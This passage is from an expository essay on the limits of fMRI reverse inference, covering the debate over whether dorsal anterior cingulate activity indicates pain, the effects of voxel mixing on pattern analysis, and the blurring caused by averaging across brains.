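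His main statistical objection was that a z-score measures how confident a researcher can be that two things are associated, not how strongly they are associated. In the invented table above, ten times as many studies in the same proportions would raise z from 13 to 41, but the share of active studies that concern pain would stay at 13.5%.

Yarkoni got different results when he used each term's frequency in the database as its prior. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies, and in most dACC voxels, activity raised the probability that a study used the word to no more than 10%. The highest values anywhere in the brain, 15 to 20%, were in the posterior insula. "Motor" occurs in about 18% of studies, and its probability given activity was well above that of "pain" throughout the dACC, even though "pain" had higher z-scores in most of the region. Yarkoni concluded that "motor" is by a wide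 margin the best choice for someone who has to name one process from dACC activity, but that it would be wiser not to name any.

Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged the effect of the prior in their article, warning that a posterior of 0.82, for example, does not mean an 82% chance of pain, because Neurosynth sets every prior to 0.5. That prior gives starting odds of 1, so a posterior of 0.82 implies a Bayes factor of 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. At a prior of 3.5%, the starting odds are 0.035/0.965, or 0.036. Multiplying by 4.6 gives posterior odds of 0.165, which is a probability of about 14%.

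| Probability of pain before the scan | After activity with a Bayes factor of 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 3.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 98% |

In Yarkoni's example of a very low prior, people in a study are shown pictures and never touched. A researcher might put the chance that they are in pain at 1%, and activity in the dACC should barely change that estimate.

In their blog response, which Yarkoni quotes, Lieberman and Eisenberger said they wanted to know whether the evidence accumulated across studies supported an inference from dACC activity to pain, and had never meant to compare effect sizes. Yarkoni asked what such support could amount to if activity in the region meant pain only 5% of the time. He is right about the use of z-scores, because a reverse inference is a claim about probability. But the error did not affect the ranking of the four words. Lieberman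 and Eisenberger had also plotted the posteriors, and reported that these gave much the same picture as the z-scores. Pain ranked first on both measures, as long as every word started from the same prior.

### Which prior is fair?

In the 2016 letter *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, classified studies by reading them instead of using an automatic word count. They took one of the seven points where pain had been significant and found 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of it. They then read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and classified each study by topic. Pain was the topic of 12%, and pain, touch and other bodily sensations together accounted for 19%. Cognition accounted for 50%, and social and emotional processes for 20%. The rest were hard to classify or irrelevant.

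The 50% combines many different processes, so comparing it with pain alone is unfair. Language, emotion, attention and memory were each about as common as pain. Wager and colleagues also pointed out that electrical recordings had found only a small minority of dACC neurons to be pain-related, and that the region contains about 550 million neurons. They saw no reason to expect one or two words to describe what all those neurons do.

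*Reply to Wager et al* (Torre, Lieberman and colleagues, 2016) argued that the hand count mostly measured how popular each topic is among researchers. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 memory studies and 80 of 400 pain studies report activation at a location. More memory studies than pain studies report it, but a pain study is four times as likely to do so. The paper called this likelihood the hit rate. Cognitive terms had up to five times as many studies in Neurosynth as pain terms, so they could dominate a simple count even with very low hit rates.

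Torre and colleagues estimated that pain studies made up 18% of the studies at the same location, compared with Wager's 12%. After they corrected for the number of studies on each topic, the share rose to 34%. The largest share for any cognitive term was 7%, and all the cognitive terms combined had a smaller share than pain. They then compared pain studies with equal numbers of executive, conflict and salience studies throughout the dACC, and found an average posterior probability of 0.68 for pain.

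This is a serious reply, as Yarkoni's example helps to show. "Motor" has a prior of 18%. If activity in the dACC carried no information about movement, so that the Bayes factor was 1, the posterior for "motor" would still be 18%, which is higher than the 14% for pain with a Bayes factor of 4.6. The posterior for "fear", which occurs in only 2% of studies, never rose above 5% anywhere in the brain. These frequencies are the right priors for guessing the topic of a study drawn at random from the database, but they don't show what the dACC does. Yarkoni himself wrote that the 3.5% prior for pain probably misrepresents how often people are in pain, and that he and his colleagues had fixed the priors at 0.5 for this reason.

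The two sides also differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions. If 3.5% of all studies concern pain and 12% of those reporting activity at Wager's location do, the Bayes factor is about 3.8. This estimate is rough because it mixes a count of words with a count of topics. But 3.8 and 4.6 are both moderate evidence on the scale Poldrack used for Broca's area, and both are higher than the 2.3 he found there for language. Activity in the dACC makes pain several times more likely, but pain remains unlikely for most experiments.

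Equal priors are not necessarily fair, however, because the result depends on how researchers divide the mind into categories. Suppose that 20% of pain studies report activation at a location and that studies of any cognitive process do so 5% of the time. If the list contains "pain" and "cognition", each with a prior of 0.5, the posterior for pain is 80%. If it contains "pain", "memory", "attention", "conflict" and "planning", each with a prior of 0.2, the posterior for pain falls to 50%, even though the activation rates are the same.

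The Bayes factor also depends on which topics researchers study. Neurosynth calculates it by comparing pain studies with all other studies, whose rate of activity depends on their topics. In the invented table, that rate was 5% and the Bayes factor was 4. Suppose one in twenty of the other studies concerns reward, and 20% of reward studies report activity in the voxel. If reward studies grew to half of the other studies, the overall rate among those studies would rise from 5% to 12%. The Bayes factor for pain would then fall from 4 to about 1.7, even with the prior set to 0.5.

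### What "selective" was supposed to mean

Part of the dispute was over the word "selective" in the title. In their blog response, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished a strong sense, in which pain and nothing else activates the dACC, from a weak one, in which pain is a more reliable source of activation than the other terms of interest. They had meant the weak sense, and said they would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated". They also pointed out that the 2011 Neurosynth article had described regions as selectively associated with a term after comparing, as far as they could tell, only three terms.

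Both senses differ from selectivity defined as a ratio of probabilities, which has no cut-off and includes every alternative. Yarkoni thought the weak sense was far too easy to satisfy, because the researcher chooses the terms of interest. By leaving out the right competing terms, someone could use Neurosynth to write articles claiming that the dACC is selective for fear, for reward and for autonomic control (the regulation of heartbeat, sweating and other bodily functions). He proposed that a selective region should be robustly associated with one function and only negligibly associated with all other readily available alternatives, including the main candidates in the literature. Neurosynth offered more than 3,000 terms at the time, so these alternatives were easy to check.

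Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had left fear and autonomic control out of the main comparison because these belong to the same family as pain. They argued that the dACC acts as an alarm, which pain, fear and anxiety can all set off. Their article did map several emotion words. "Distress", "fear" and "negative affect" each had a small cluster in the dACC, and "reward" had one further forward that barely overlapped with pain. But if an alarm explains all these results, the article's title should have described the dACC as an alarm rather than as selective for pain. Yarkoni added that putting these states in the same family was a strong claim, which Lieberman and Eisenberger had assumed without evidence. Wager and colleagues also thought that a region serving hunger and social rejection could hardly be selective for pain.

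The data support the narrower conclusion that, in this literature, dACC activity is associated more with terms for pain than with terms for executive control, conflict or salience. This is evidence against the idea that the region responds to pain only because pain is salient or demands control. But the data don't establish whether pain is the best description of what the region does, because the main comparison omitted several of the strongest alternatives.

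### What more studies cannot fix

A larger database only gives more precise estimates of the same quantities. Neurosynth estimates how often papers that use a certain word report an activation peak near a certain location, which differs in three ways from the probability that a person is undergoing a mental process.

The first gap is between words and processes. "Clinically" had the highest z-score at one of the eight points, presumably because studies of pain often involve patients, and nobody thinks that the dACC has a clinical function. Most authors use "pain" in much the same way. "Salience" has several meanings, as Wager and colleagues note, so a search for it collects studies with little in common. A word used consistently may therefore produce a higher z-score than one used loosely, even if the brain handles the two processes alike. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that loose words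 such as "executive" and "motor" give strong results in other regions, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Word counts also miss processes that authors take for granted. Participants press buttons in many experiments, but only 18% of the studies use "motor" often enough to count.

Coordinates are also a poor substitute for maps. They leave out how strong each response was, and Neurosynth treats decreases in activity listed in a table the same as increases. It also attaches every word in an article's text to every coordinate, even though the article may report twenty comparisons, so a pain study's control task can contribute to the map for "pain".

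Finally, researchers choose what to study and what to report. As Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge, they are more likely to report activity in a region where they expect to find it. Suppose that 10% of pain studies and 5% of other studies would report activity in the dACC if everyone used the same methods. The Bayes factor would then be 2. If pain researchers search the region more carefully and report activity there in 20% of their studies, the Bayes factor rises to 4. A hundred thousand more studies by people with the same habits would make researchers more confident in the inflated figure without correcting it.

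Later tools such as topic models address some of these problems by replacing single words with groups of words that tend to appear together, so that "pain", "painful" and "noxious" count as one subject. Lieberman and Eisenberger used two such topics from Neurosynth. One was weighted towards general and emotional words for pain, and its reverse map included the dACC. The other was weighted towards touch and bodily sensation, and its map showed the somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula but not the dACC. This suggests that the dACC has more to do with how unpleasant pain is than with where it is felt, a distinction that the map for the single word "pain" did not show.

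A meta-analysis of nearly 10,000 studies divided the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, into three zones according to how activity there varied across studies. The rear zone was associated mainly with movement, and the front zone with reward, social processing and memory for events. The middle zone was associated with all three of cognitive control, pain and emotion, and its smaller subdivisions differed only subtly.

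NeuroQuery, released in 2020, predicts from a passage of text where in the brain a study fitting that description would find activity. It was trained on the full text of more than 13,000 articles, and it handles rare words by using data on related ones, which makes its maps more stable for topics with few studies. But because it predicts brain activity from text, it supports only forward inference.

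Neurosynth Compose is a website where researchers do the sorting themselves. They search for studies, exclude unsuitable ones, correct the coordinates, label the individual comparisons and run the meta-analysis. Sorting by hand can remove a pain study's control task, or a decrease in activity that automatic sorting would have mistaken for an increase. But it takes a lot of work, and the result again depends on someone's judgment about which tasks involve which processes. It also can't recover the parts of a scan that were never published.

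### A test with whole brain maps

Kragel and colleagues (2018) collected participants' individual brain maps instead of using word counts or coordinates. They had data from 270 people in 18 studies, six each on pain, cognitive control and negative emotion. Each domain included three kinds of task, with two studies of each kind. Cognitive control, for example, included working memory and conflict between responses. Wager, who had led the letter against Lieberman and Eisenberger, was one of the researchers.

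The design let them separate explanations that Neurosynth mixes together. Two people's patterns of activity might resemble each other because both people were in the same study, with the same scanner and procedure, because they performed the same kind of task, or because their tasks belonged to the same domain. Kragel and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributed to the similarity in different parts of the medial frontal cortex. If a pattern reflected pain in general, people who felt different kinds of pain in different laboratories should share it, and people doing a memory task should not.

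They found such patterns for all three domains, in different places. The pain patterns were in the anterior midcingulate cortex, which covers much of what Lieberman and Eisenberger called the dACC. The cognitive control patterns were in parts of the dorsal midcingulate, and the negative emotion patterns were lower and further forward, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A single process common to all three, such as salience, would not produce this result.

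These results partly support Lieberman and Eisenberger, since pain had its own pattern in roughly the place they said and did not reduce to cognitive control. A separate experiment, which produced pain, conflict and prediction errors (mismatches between what people expected and what happened) in the same participants, gave similar results. The cognitive effects overlapped in the upper part of the region, and the effects of pain lay below them. But the effects of prediction errors extended across the upper dACC and into the motor area above it, so the border was less clear than the Neurosynth maps had suggested.

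Neither result shows that the dACC is selective for pain. Kragel and colleagues compared three domains, which did not include reward or movement. Critics have also pointed out that painful stimuli are intense while difficult choices are only slightly unpleasant, so strong responses to pain could mask a similarity between the two. And a pattern specific to pain can exist in tissue that responds just as strongly to other things.

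## What is lost inside a voxel, and can pattern analysis recover it?

A brain region can show a pattern specific to pain and also respond to other things, because even a single voxel contains far more neurons than a scanner can separate. Neighbouring neurons may have quite different functions, and fMRI records only their combined effect. Pattern analysis recovers some of the lost detail, and the amount depends on how the neurons are arranged. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the method's successes.

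### How many neurons share a voxel

In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis examined the 300 most-cited cognitive fMRI studies and found an average voxel volume of 55 cubic millimetres. Blood vessels fill less than 3% of that space. He estimated that the rest holds 5.5 million neurons, 22 to 55 billion synapses, 22 km of dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and 220 km of axons (the fibres that send them).

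The number of neurons looks too high by his own figures. He gives an average density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which makes 1.1 to 1.65 million in such a voxel. The larger number may come from treating the roughly 100,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of the brain's surface as if they filled one cubic millimetre, although the cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick. The table applies the lower density to several voxel sizes.

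| Voxel | Volume (mm³) | Neurons, if all of it is cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the 300 studies | 55 | 1,100,000–1,650,000 |
| 3 mm cube | 27 | 540,000–810,000 |
| 2 mm cube, as in Tuckute and colleagues' language scans | 8 | 160,000–240,000 |
| 1 mm cube | 1 | 20,000–30,000 |
| 0.5 mm cube | 0.125 | 2,500–3,750 |

Smaller voxels don't help much if the signal is blurred. The finest blood vessels lie about 0.05 mm apart, but they drain into larger veins, which carry the change in oxygen away from the neurons that caused it. Activity at a single point of cortex would therefore show up as a smear. In 2005, Parkes and colleagues measured the smear's width as about 3.9 mm at 3 tesla, the magnetic field strength of most research scanners. In 2007, Shmuel and colleagues measured about 2.3 mm at 7 tesla. Stronger fields help because more of the signal comes from small vessels near the neurons.

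Researchers usually blur the images again during analysis to suppress noise. Logothetis estimates that this often makes the effective voxel two to three times larger. The combined width of two blurs is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared widths, so smoothing by 6 mm turns a 3.9 mm blur into one of √(3.9² + 6²), or 7.2 mm. At 7 tesla the result is 6.4 mm, which loses most of the benefit of the stronger scanner. Any averaging over people blurs the map further.

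### Two kinds of neuron, one response

Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons. Half respond only to A, half respond only to B, and each active neuron adds one unit to the signal. A and B each produce 50,000 units, so the contrast between them is zero. A voxel in which every neuron responds to both at half strength would also produce 50,000 units each time. The scanner therefore gives the same readings for neurons that each respond to only one of the two as for neurons that don't distinguish A from B.

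If 60% of the neurons respond only to A and 40% only to B, the signals are 60,000 and 40,000 units, a ratio of 1.5. A researcher might conclude that the tissue prefers A but also handles B, when no neuron in it responds to both. The same ratio would arise if every neuron responded 1.5 times as strongly to A as to B. Mixing also helps explain why the Bayes factor for Broca's area fell as Poldrack enlarged his cube, though mixing starts at scales much smaller than a cube.

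The size of a response is also ambiguous, because ten thousand neurons at full strength add as much to the signal as a hundred thousand at a tenth of that strength. According to Logothetis, this is one reason researchers can't use the size of the BOLD signal to compare the amount of neural activity between two regions, or between two tasks within one region. Neurons that are essential to a function may hardly change the signal if there are few of them.

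Visual area V5 is a real example of mixing. In monkeys, the vast majority of V5 neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. Since the area has neurons for every direction, dots moving left or right should produce similar signals in a large voxel. Researchers first located human V5 by finding a region that responds more to moving images than to still ones, but that comparison can't show whether its neurons are sensitive to direction.

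### Does the signal recover when the stimulus changes?

Repetition suppression, also known as fMRI adaptation, is an attempt to separate neurons that share a voxel. When a person sees the same thing repeatedly, the response to it usually falls. The researcher shows one stimulus, A, until the signal has dropped and then switches to another, B. The signal should recover if B engages different neurons, because those should not have adapted to A, and stay low if B engages the same ones.

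In the voxel described above, suppose that repetition cuts a neuron's response by 40%. The two arrangements gave the same reading before, but they now differ:

| | Response to A after repeated A | Response to B after repeated A |
|---|---|---|
| Half the neurons respond to A, half to B | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Every neuron responds to both | 30,000 | 30,000 |

This works only if the neurons in that voxel are the ones that have adapted. Logothetis points out that a region may instead receive weaker input from another region that has adapted. It would then show the same recovery without having any neurons that distinguish A from B. Researchers also rely on single-neuron recordings to interpret adaptation, and findings from one brain area may not hold in another.

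Attention is another problem, as researchers found in studies of V5. After people watch something move in one direction for a while, a still image appears to drift the other way. This illusion, the motion after-effect, supposedly arises because neurons that respond to the first direction have adapted and no longer inhibit those that respond to the opposite direction. One group found that a still image produced a larger fMRI response after movement in one direction than after movement in both directions, which causes no illusion. They took this as a sign that human V5 contains direction-selective neurons.

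But an image that seems to move is also more interesting to look at, and attention strongly affects the BOLD signal. When a later experiment equalized attention across the two conditions by having participants do another visual task at the same time, the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well have direction-selective neurons, as monkey V5 does, but the original adaptation result wasn't good evidence for them.

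### Reading the tilt of a line from coarse voxels

Pattern analysis uses small differences between voxels instead. Suppose that 55% of the neurons in one voxel prefer A and 45% prefer B, and that a second voxel has the opposite mixture. The average signal across the two is the same for A and B. The difference between them is not, since A favours the first voxel and B the second. A classifier detects this by giving each voxel a weight, w, multiplying it by the voxel's signal, x, and adding up the results:

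score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b

It outputs "A" if the score is above zero and "B" if the score is below zero, and b shifts the dividing line. In the example, weights of +1 and −1 give a score of +10 for A and −10 for B.

A classifier can combine many voxels that are almost useless individually. Suppose a voxel's average signal differs between A and B by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A guess based on that voxel would be right 54% of the time. If the noise in each voxel were independent, accuracy would rise to 76% with 50 such voxels and 84% with 100. Noise in neighbouring voxels is often correlated, so the gain in a real scan may be smaller.

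Two studies from 2005, which Weiskopf describes, made the method famous. Kamitani and Tong showed people gratings (parallel stripes) tilted at 45 or 135 degrees and trained a classifier on voxels in visual areas V1 to V4. They then overlaid the two gratings and asked people to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended grating with nearly 80% accuracy. Haynes and Rees showed a different image to each eye, which makes perception alternate between the two. Their classifier used 50 voxels in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, to predict which image the person was aware of at a given moment, also with about 80% accuracy.

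The grating result was surprising because V1 neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns about half a millimetre wide, so a voxel 3 mm wide covers some 36 columns. Kamitani and Tong suggested that each voxel contains slightly more columns for some tilts than for others. If there were only two kinds of column and they were scattered at random, a typical voxel might have 21 of one kind and 15 of the other instead of 18 of each. Real columns alternate more regularly, so the imbalance would be smaller, but a classifier might combine many small imbalances. On this account, pattern analysis can detect structures much finer than a voxel.

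Freeman and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation in 2011. V1 contains a map of the visual field, and they found that its voxels tend to respond a little more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A grating tilted up to the right would therefore produce stronger responses in voxels that represent the upper right and lower left of the visual field, and the opposite tilt would do the same for the other two corners. This pattern spans V1, so even large voxels can pick it up. When Freeman and colleagues removed it from the data, the classifier could no longer tell the gratings apart.

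Defenders of the column account pointed out that classifiers can tell clockwise from anticlockwise spirals, even though the lines in both can be at the same angle to the centre of gaze and differ only in which way they lean. Freeman and colleagues then found a coarse pattern in responses to spirals too, which they could predict from each voxel's position and its preference for plain gratings. In 2018, Roth, Heeger and Merriam argued that some of the apparent preference for tilt comes from the edge of the display, where the angle of the stripes affects how they meet the border.

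The coarse-map account is now better supported, because it explains both the gratings and the spirals without assuming that a scan can detect structures smaller than a voxel. The scans do contain information about tilt, which the classifiers can decode, but this is poor evidence that a scan with 3 mm voxels detects columns. Pattern analysis may work less well for properties that have no large-scale map.

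### Faces in the macaque brain

Face recognition provides a direct test, because researchers can record from individual neurons in monkeys and scan the same areas. Macaques have several face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared what the two methods could recover from these patches. The monkeys saw photographs of five men, each from five angles (Neuroskeptic, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*). The researchers recorded from neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, with one animal in both groups.

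They could decode the angle of the face from the fMRI patterns in every face patch, which agreed with the recordings. Neurons in the patches towards the front of the temporal lobe also carried a great deal of information about the identity of the man the monkey was looking at, but pattern analysis could not retrieve it from the scans. The contrast was clearest in a patch called AL, where neurons carry both kinds of information but fMRI revealed only the angle.

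Dubois and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from how the neurons cluster. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to be near one another, while those that prefer the same person are more scattered. Suppose a 1 mm voxel has 25,000 neurons and each prefers one of five men. If the preferences are scattered at random, the share of neurons that prefer a given man will typically differ from 20% by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the neurons instead come in clusters of 1,000 that all prefer the same man, the voxel has only 25 clusters, and the share will typically differ from 20% by 8 percentage points. Clustering makes the imbalance about 32 times larger without changing how any neuron responds.

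The scans and electrode recordings came mostly from different animals, and electrodes pick up large, active neurons more readily, so the two methods did not sample the same activity. These differences can't easily explain the result, though, because the scans tested angle and identity with the same scanner, animals and photographs, and noise alone would have affected both.

*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013), the thesis that contains the monkey work, also reports failures in people. Earlier recordings from patients had found neurons that respond to a particular famous person, whether the patient sees a photograph or reads the name. Dubois looked for such responses with fMRI, using film actors among others, and found no significant evidence for them, even in regions where the recordings had found these neurons. In another study, however, people viewed four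 unfamiliar faces from five angles, and scans of a face area in the right frontal lobe distinguished identity regardless of angle. In the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, information about identity was present but still mixed with information about angle.

A failure to decode something from fMRI is weak evidence that the neurons don't represent it. If pattern analysis finds angle but not identity in a region, the neurons there may still represent identity, as they do in AL.

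### What finer voxels add, and what they cost

An obvious response is to make the voxels smaller. In 2006, Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress used voxels about 1 mm wide to scan the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects in ordinary scans. They reported small clusters that responded strongly to faces next to others that responded just as selectively to things such as cars or animals. They argued that the region responds more to faces overall because it has more face clusters, much as the 60:40 voxel appears to prefer A.

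Critics soon found problems with the analysis, including one with its index of selectivity. Such an index divides the difference between two responses by their sum. Responses of 1.0 and 0.5 give 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Responses of 0.3 and −0.2 differ by the same amount but give 0.5/0.1, or 5, which suggests extreme selectivity. Small voxels often give negative responses because their signal is so noisy. A 1 mm cube returns about 1/27 of the signal of a 3 mm cube, but the noise from the scanner's electronics does not shrink with the voxel.

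Noise can also create apparent preferences. Suppose a voxel's true response to each of four categories is 1.0, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the highest of the four measurements will be about 1.5 and the other three will average about 0.8. If a researcher picks the category with the highest response in each voxel and measures selectivity with the same data, every voxel will look selective. Researchers can avoid this by picking the category with one half of the data and measuring selectivity with the other, as Tuckute and colleagues did for their language voxels.

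Grill-Spector and colleagues published a correction in 2007. Responses still varied across the region, but the corrected analysis no longer supported the claim that the region was as selective for other objects as for faces. The original idea was reasonable, since large voxels could have hidden such clusters, but it takes more data to trust differences between small voxels.

Recordings from human neurons have since supported the standard view of at least one face area. *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area* (2021) reports that most of the visually responsive neurons in a region that fMRI had identified as face-selective strongly preferred faces to objects. The voxels' preference there did reflect that of typical neurons. But neurons that all respond to faces can still differ in other ways. In a macaque face patch, neighbouring neurons fell into several groups,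 whose activity followed that of different areas elsewhere in the brain.

Scanner resolution has improved greatly since 2006. Logothetis expected human fMRI to reach voxels of 0.5 mm, and a specialised 7-tesla scanner that Feinberg and colleagues described in 2023 routinely works at 0.35 to 0.45 mm. Many other 7-tesla studies use voxels of around 0.8 mm, which are small enough to give three to five measurements through the thickness of the cortex. Researchers can therefore compare its upper, middle and deep parts, which tend to receive different inputs. With voxels that measure half a millimetre or less along the cortical surface, they can also map some columns in the visual cortex directly instead of inferring them from a classifier.

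Such scans are still far too coarse to resolve single neurons. A cube 0.4 mm wide would hold about 1,300 to 1,900 of them, and if neurons with different preferences lie side by side, the scan will still mix their signals. Veins also carry blood from the deep layers up to the surface, so activity in deep layers can appear to come from shallower ones. The finest scans often cover only part of the brain. Logothetis thought most questions would not need resolution much finer than 0.7 mm, because the important units are groups of similar neurons. Where such groups exist, as with columns, smaller voxels can reveal them. Going from 1 mm to 0.5 mm is unlikely to be enough to separate scattered neurons, like those that distinguish faces in AL.

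### Does the brain use what a classifier finds?

Two tasks may involve the same mental process even if a classifier can distinguish the brain patterns they produce. Weiskopf examines the contrary principle, that distinguishable patterns imply different processes, which he finds implicit in many studies. In the case of the gratings, a person who looks at stripes tilted left and then right is presumably doing the same kind of thing both times. The patterns differ because the content differs, and a classifier's accuracy can't show whether a difference lies in the content or in the process that handles it.

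His next objection concerns maps that colour each voxel by its weight. A large weight may seem to mark the place where the brain holds the information, but a classifier can give its largest weight to a voxel that has none. Suppose voxel 1 contains the signal of interest plus twice some shared noise, say from breathing, while voxel 2 contains only the noise:

voxel 1 = signal + 2 × noise
voxel 2 = noise

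The best classifier subtracts twice voxel 2's activity from voxel 1's, which leaves only the signal. Voxel 2 gets twice the weight of voxel 1 even though its activity alone can't distinguish the conditions. Critics have replied that this happens only when the signal is weak compared with the noise. Weiskopf answers that researchers often don't know whether this is true of their data.

The weights can also change when researchers retrain a classifier. In one study that Weiskopf cites, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 72% to chance, depending on its settings. When the classifier was most accurate, its weight maps had zero correlation between repetitions, and the correlation rose to 0.5 only as accuracy fell to chance. In another comparison, the best classifiers agreed on the five most important regions but not on their order, and the total number of regions they used ranged from 10 to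 106. A weight map from a single classifier is therefore a poor guide to where a process takes place.

Researchers can avoid much of this by training the classifier on one region at a time. If it works with voxels from V1 alone, the V1 signal must contain some relevant difference. But the rest of the brain may not use that difference, so Weiskopf's more basic point still holds.

Haynes and Rees's classifier used V1 activity measured with fMRI to predict which of two competing images a person was aware of. V1 activity could predict this without helping to decide which image the person sees. Logothetis reports that only a small fraction of V1 neurons in monkeys change their firing when perception flips. In human scans, however, the V1 signal changes nearly as much as it does when the images themselves alternate. He attributes the mismatch to feedback from higher areas, which can alter blood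 flow in V1 without much changing the firing of its neurons. If he is right, the classifier could predict well what people saw by detecting the effects in V1 of a decision made elsewhere.

Del Pinal and Nathan could reply that they want to know which process is at work, and that its location doesn't matter. A classifier can help if researchers train it on one task and test it on another, but the evidence may be slight. Knops and colleagues trained a classifier on activity in a region high in the parietal lobe to tell leftward from rightward eye movements, then applied it to scans of people doing arithmetic. It labelled 61% of additions "right" and 49% of subtractions "left". It must therefore have labelled the other 51% of subtractions "right", so that label favours addition over subtraction by a Bayes factor of only 0.61/0.51, or 1.2. Even a much higher figure wouldn't show what the two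 tasks share. The region might direct the eyes, or it might perform some more abstract operation that both tasks need.

Comparing the patterns with behaviour brings researchers closer to what the brain uses. Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode whether people were looking at something animate from activity throughout the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas involved in recognising objects. But only some of those areas had patterns that were related to how quickly people categorised the images. Those areas are better candidates for a role in the decision, although their activity might also follow from a decision made elsewhere, and researchers would have to disrupt that activity to find out.

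## What does averaging over brains hide, and do individual localizers recover it?

Group analysis adds a second kind of blurring to the one within each brain, because the same template position may hold different tissue in different people. Where neighbouring areas have different functions, averaging can make them look like one area with both, and scanning more people doesn't fix this. Researchers can avoid it by scanning a few people for many hours, or by using a functional localizer to find the area separately in each person.

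### Two selective regions that look like one

Suppose everyone has two regions, each 10 mm wide, side by side along a line. Region A responds only to sentences and region B only to difficult tasks. After alignment to the template, the pair's position along the line still varies between people, with a standard deviation of 8 mm.

Nobody in the group has tissue that responds to both sentences and difficult tasks, but the group average can suggest otherwise. At the template position where region A is centred on average, 47% of people have their own region A, because their shift is less than 5 mm in either direction. Another 24% have region B there, because their pair of regions has shifted by 5 to 15 mm in A's direction. The rest have neither. The group average at this position therefore shows about half of A's true response to sentences and a quarter of B's true response to difficult tasks.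 A researcher might conclude that the tissue prefers language but also helps with other hard tasks. At the average border between the regions, each region covers the position in 39% of people, so the tissue seems to do both jobs equally.

The size of the error depends on how much the regions shift compared with their width:

| Standard deviation of the shift | People with A at A's average centre | People with B there |
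|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 99% | under 1% |
| 4 mm | 79% | 11% |
| 8 mm | 47% | 24% |

Adding participants makes the false overlap look more certain. Suppose each region's true response is 1 unit and each person's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 people, the average response to difficult tasks at A's centre has a t-value of about 1.8. With 100 people it is 3.6, which passes the common threshold of p < 0.001. The statistics are correct, since the average response is above zero. The researcher's mistake is to attribute the responses to one piece of tissue when they come from different tissue in different people.

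The position of a brain area varies from person to person. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) point out in *Divide and conquer* that area V1 follows the same groove in everyone's brain but lands at different template positions. Software that aligns the folds of the cortex matches visual areas better, but it improves the match little for areas in the temporal lobe that respond most strongly to faces or other categories. Postmortem studies have also shown that the folds don't reliably mark the boundaries between types of tissue.

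Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, measured how the location of language responses varied across 806 people. In each person, they marked the 10% of the brain's voxels that responded most strongly to language relative to a control condition. They then counted how many people had a mark at each position in the template brain. The most consistent position was marked in 82% of people. The maximum rose to 90% when they aligned the cortical surfaces instead, though they also took the top 10% from the surface alone, which may have contributed. Some of the disagreement between people must be measurement noise, which they limited by excluding sessions in which the two halves of the data gave conflicting maps.

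### What many hours of scanning reveal

With enough data from one person, a researcher can draw a detailed map without averaging over people. Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned four women in 24 sessions each. Every session included about seven minutes of rest, giving nearly three hours of resting data per person. They analyzed functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the BOLD signals of two places. Places whose signals rise and fall together presumably belong to one network.

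Braga and Buckner studied the default network, the set of regions that featured in the dispute over moral dilemmas. Using half of each woman's sessions, they picked a point in the left prefrontal cortex and mapped everything that correlated with it. A neighbouring point gave a different map. Both maps resembled the default network seen in group studies, but their regions lay next to each other in at least eight parts of the cortex, and sometimes one network's region surrounded the other's. Only the first network, network A, correlated with the parahippocampal cortex, which adjoins the brain's main memory structure.

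They then tested the division on the other twelve sessions. For each of five parts of the cortex, they had already chosen one target point in each network. They tested whether A's prefrontal point correlated more with A's target and B's prefrontal point more with B's. All 20 tests, five in each woman, were significant, although only two women showed a clear reversal in the medial prefrontal cortex. Next, they applied one woman's points to another woman's scans. The points had formed two distinct clusters in the first woman's own scans, but the clusters almost vanished in the other woman's. Averaging over brains would blur the clusters in the same way.

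*Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition* reports the same two networks in each of five people. Resting scans can't show what either network does, and Braga and Buckner left open whether the two have different functions. Two of the four women in the study also had noticeably blurrier maps, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) went further by combining resting scans with tasks. Textbooks show the strip of cortex that controls movement as containing a continuous map of the body, from the foot at the top to the face at the bottom. Using 3 to 30 hours of resting data from each of seven adults, the team found that three other regions interrupt this map, alternating with the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. These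 regions correlated strongly with one another and with a network involved in controlling actions, including part of the dACC.

All seven people had the pattern, and it reappeared in separate data from the same people. Two of them spent about four hours each performing different movements in the scanner. Moving a hand or a foot activated the matching area, while tensing the abdomen or raising an eyebrow activated several of the in-between regions at once. In another task, these regions were more active while people planned a movement than while they made it. *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026, preprint) reports a similar result, with 3.4 times more activity during the cue to move than during the movement.

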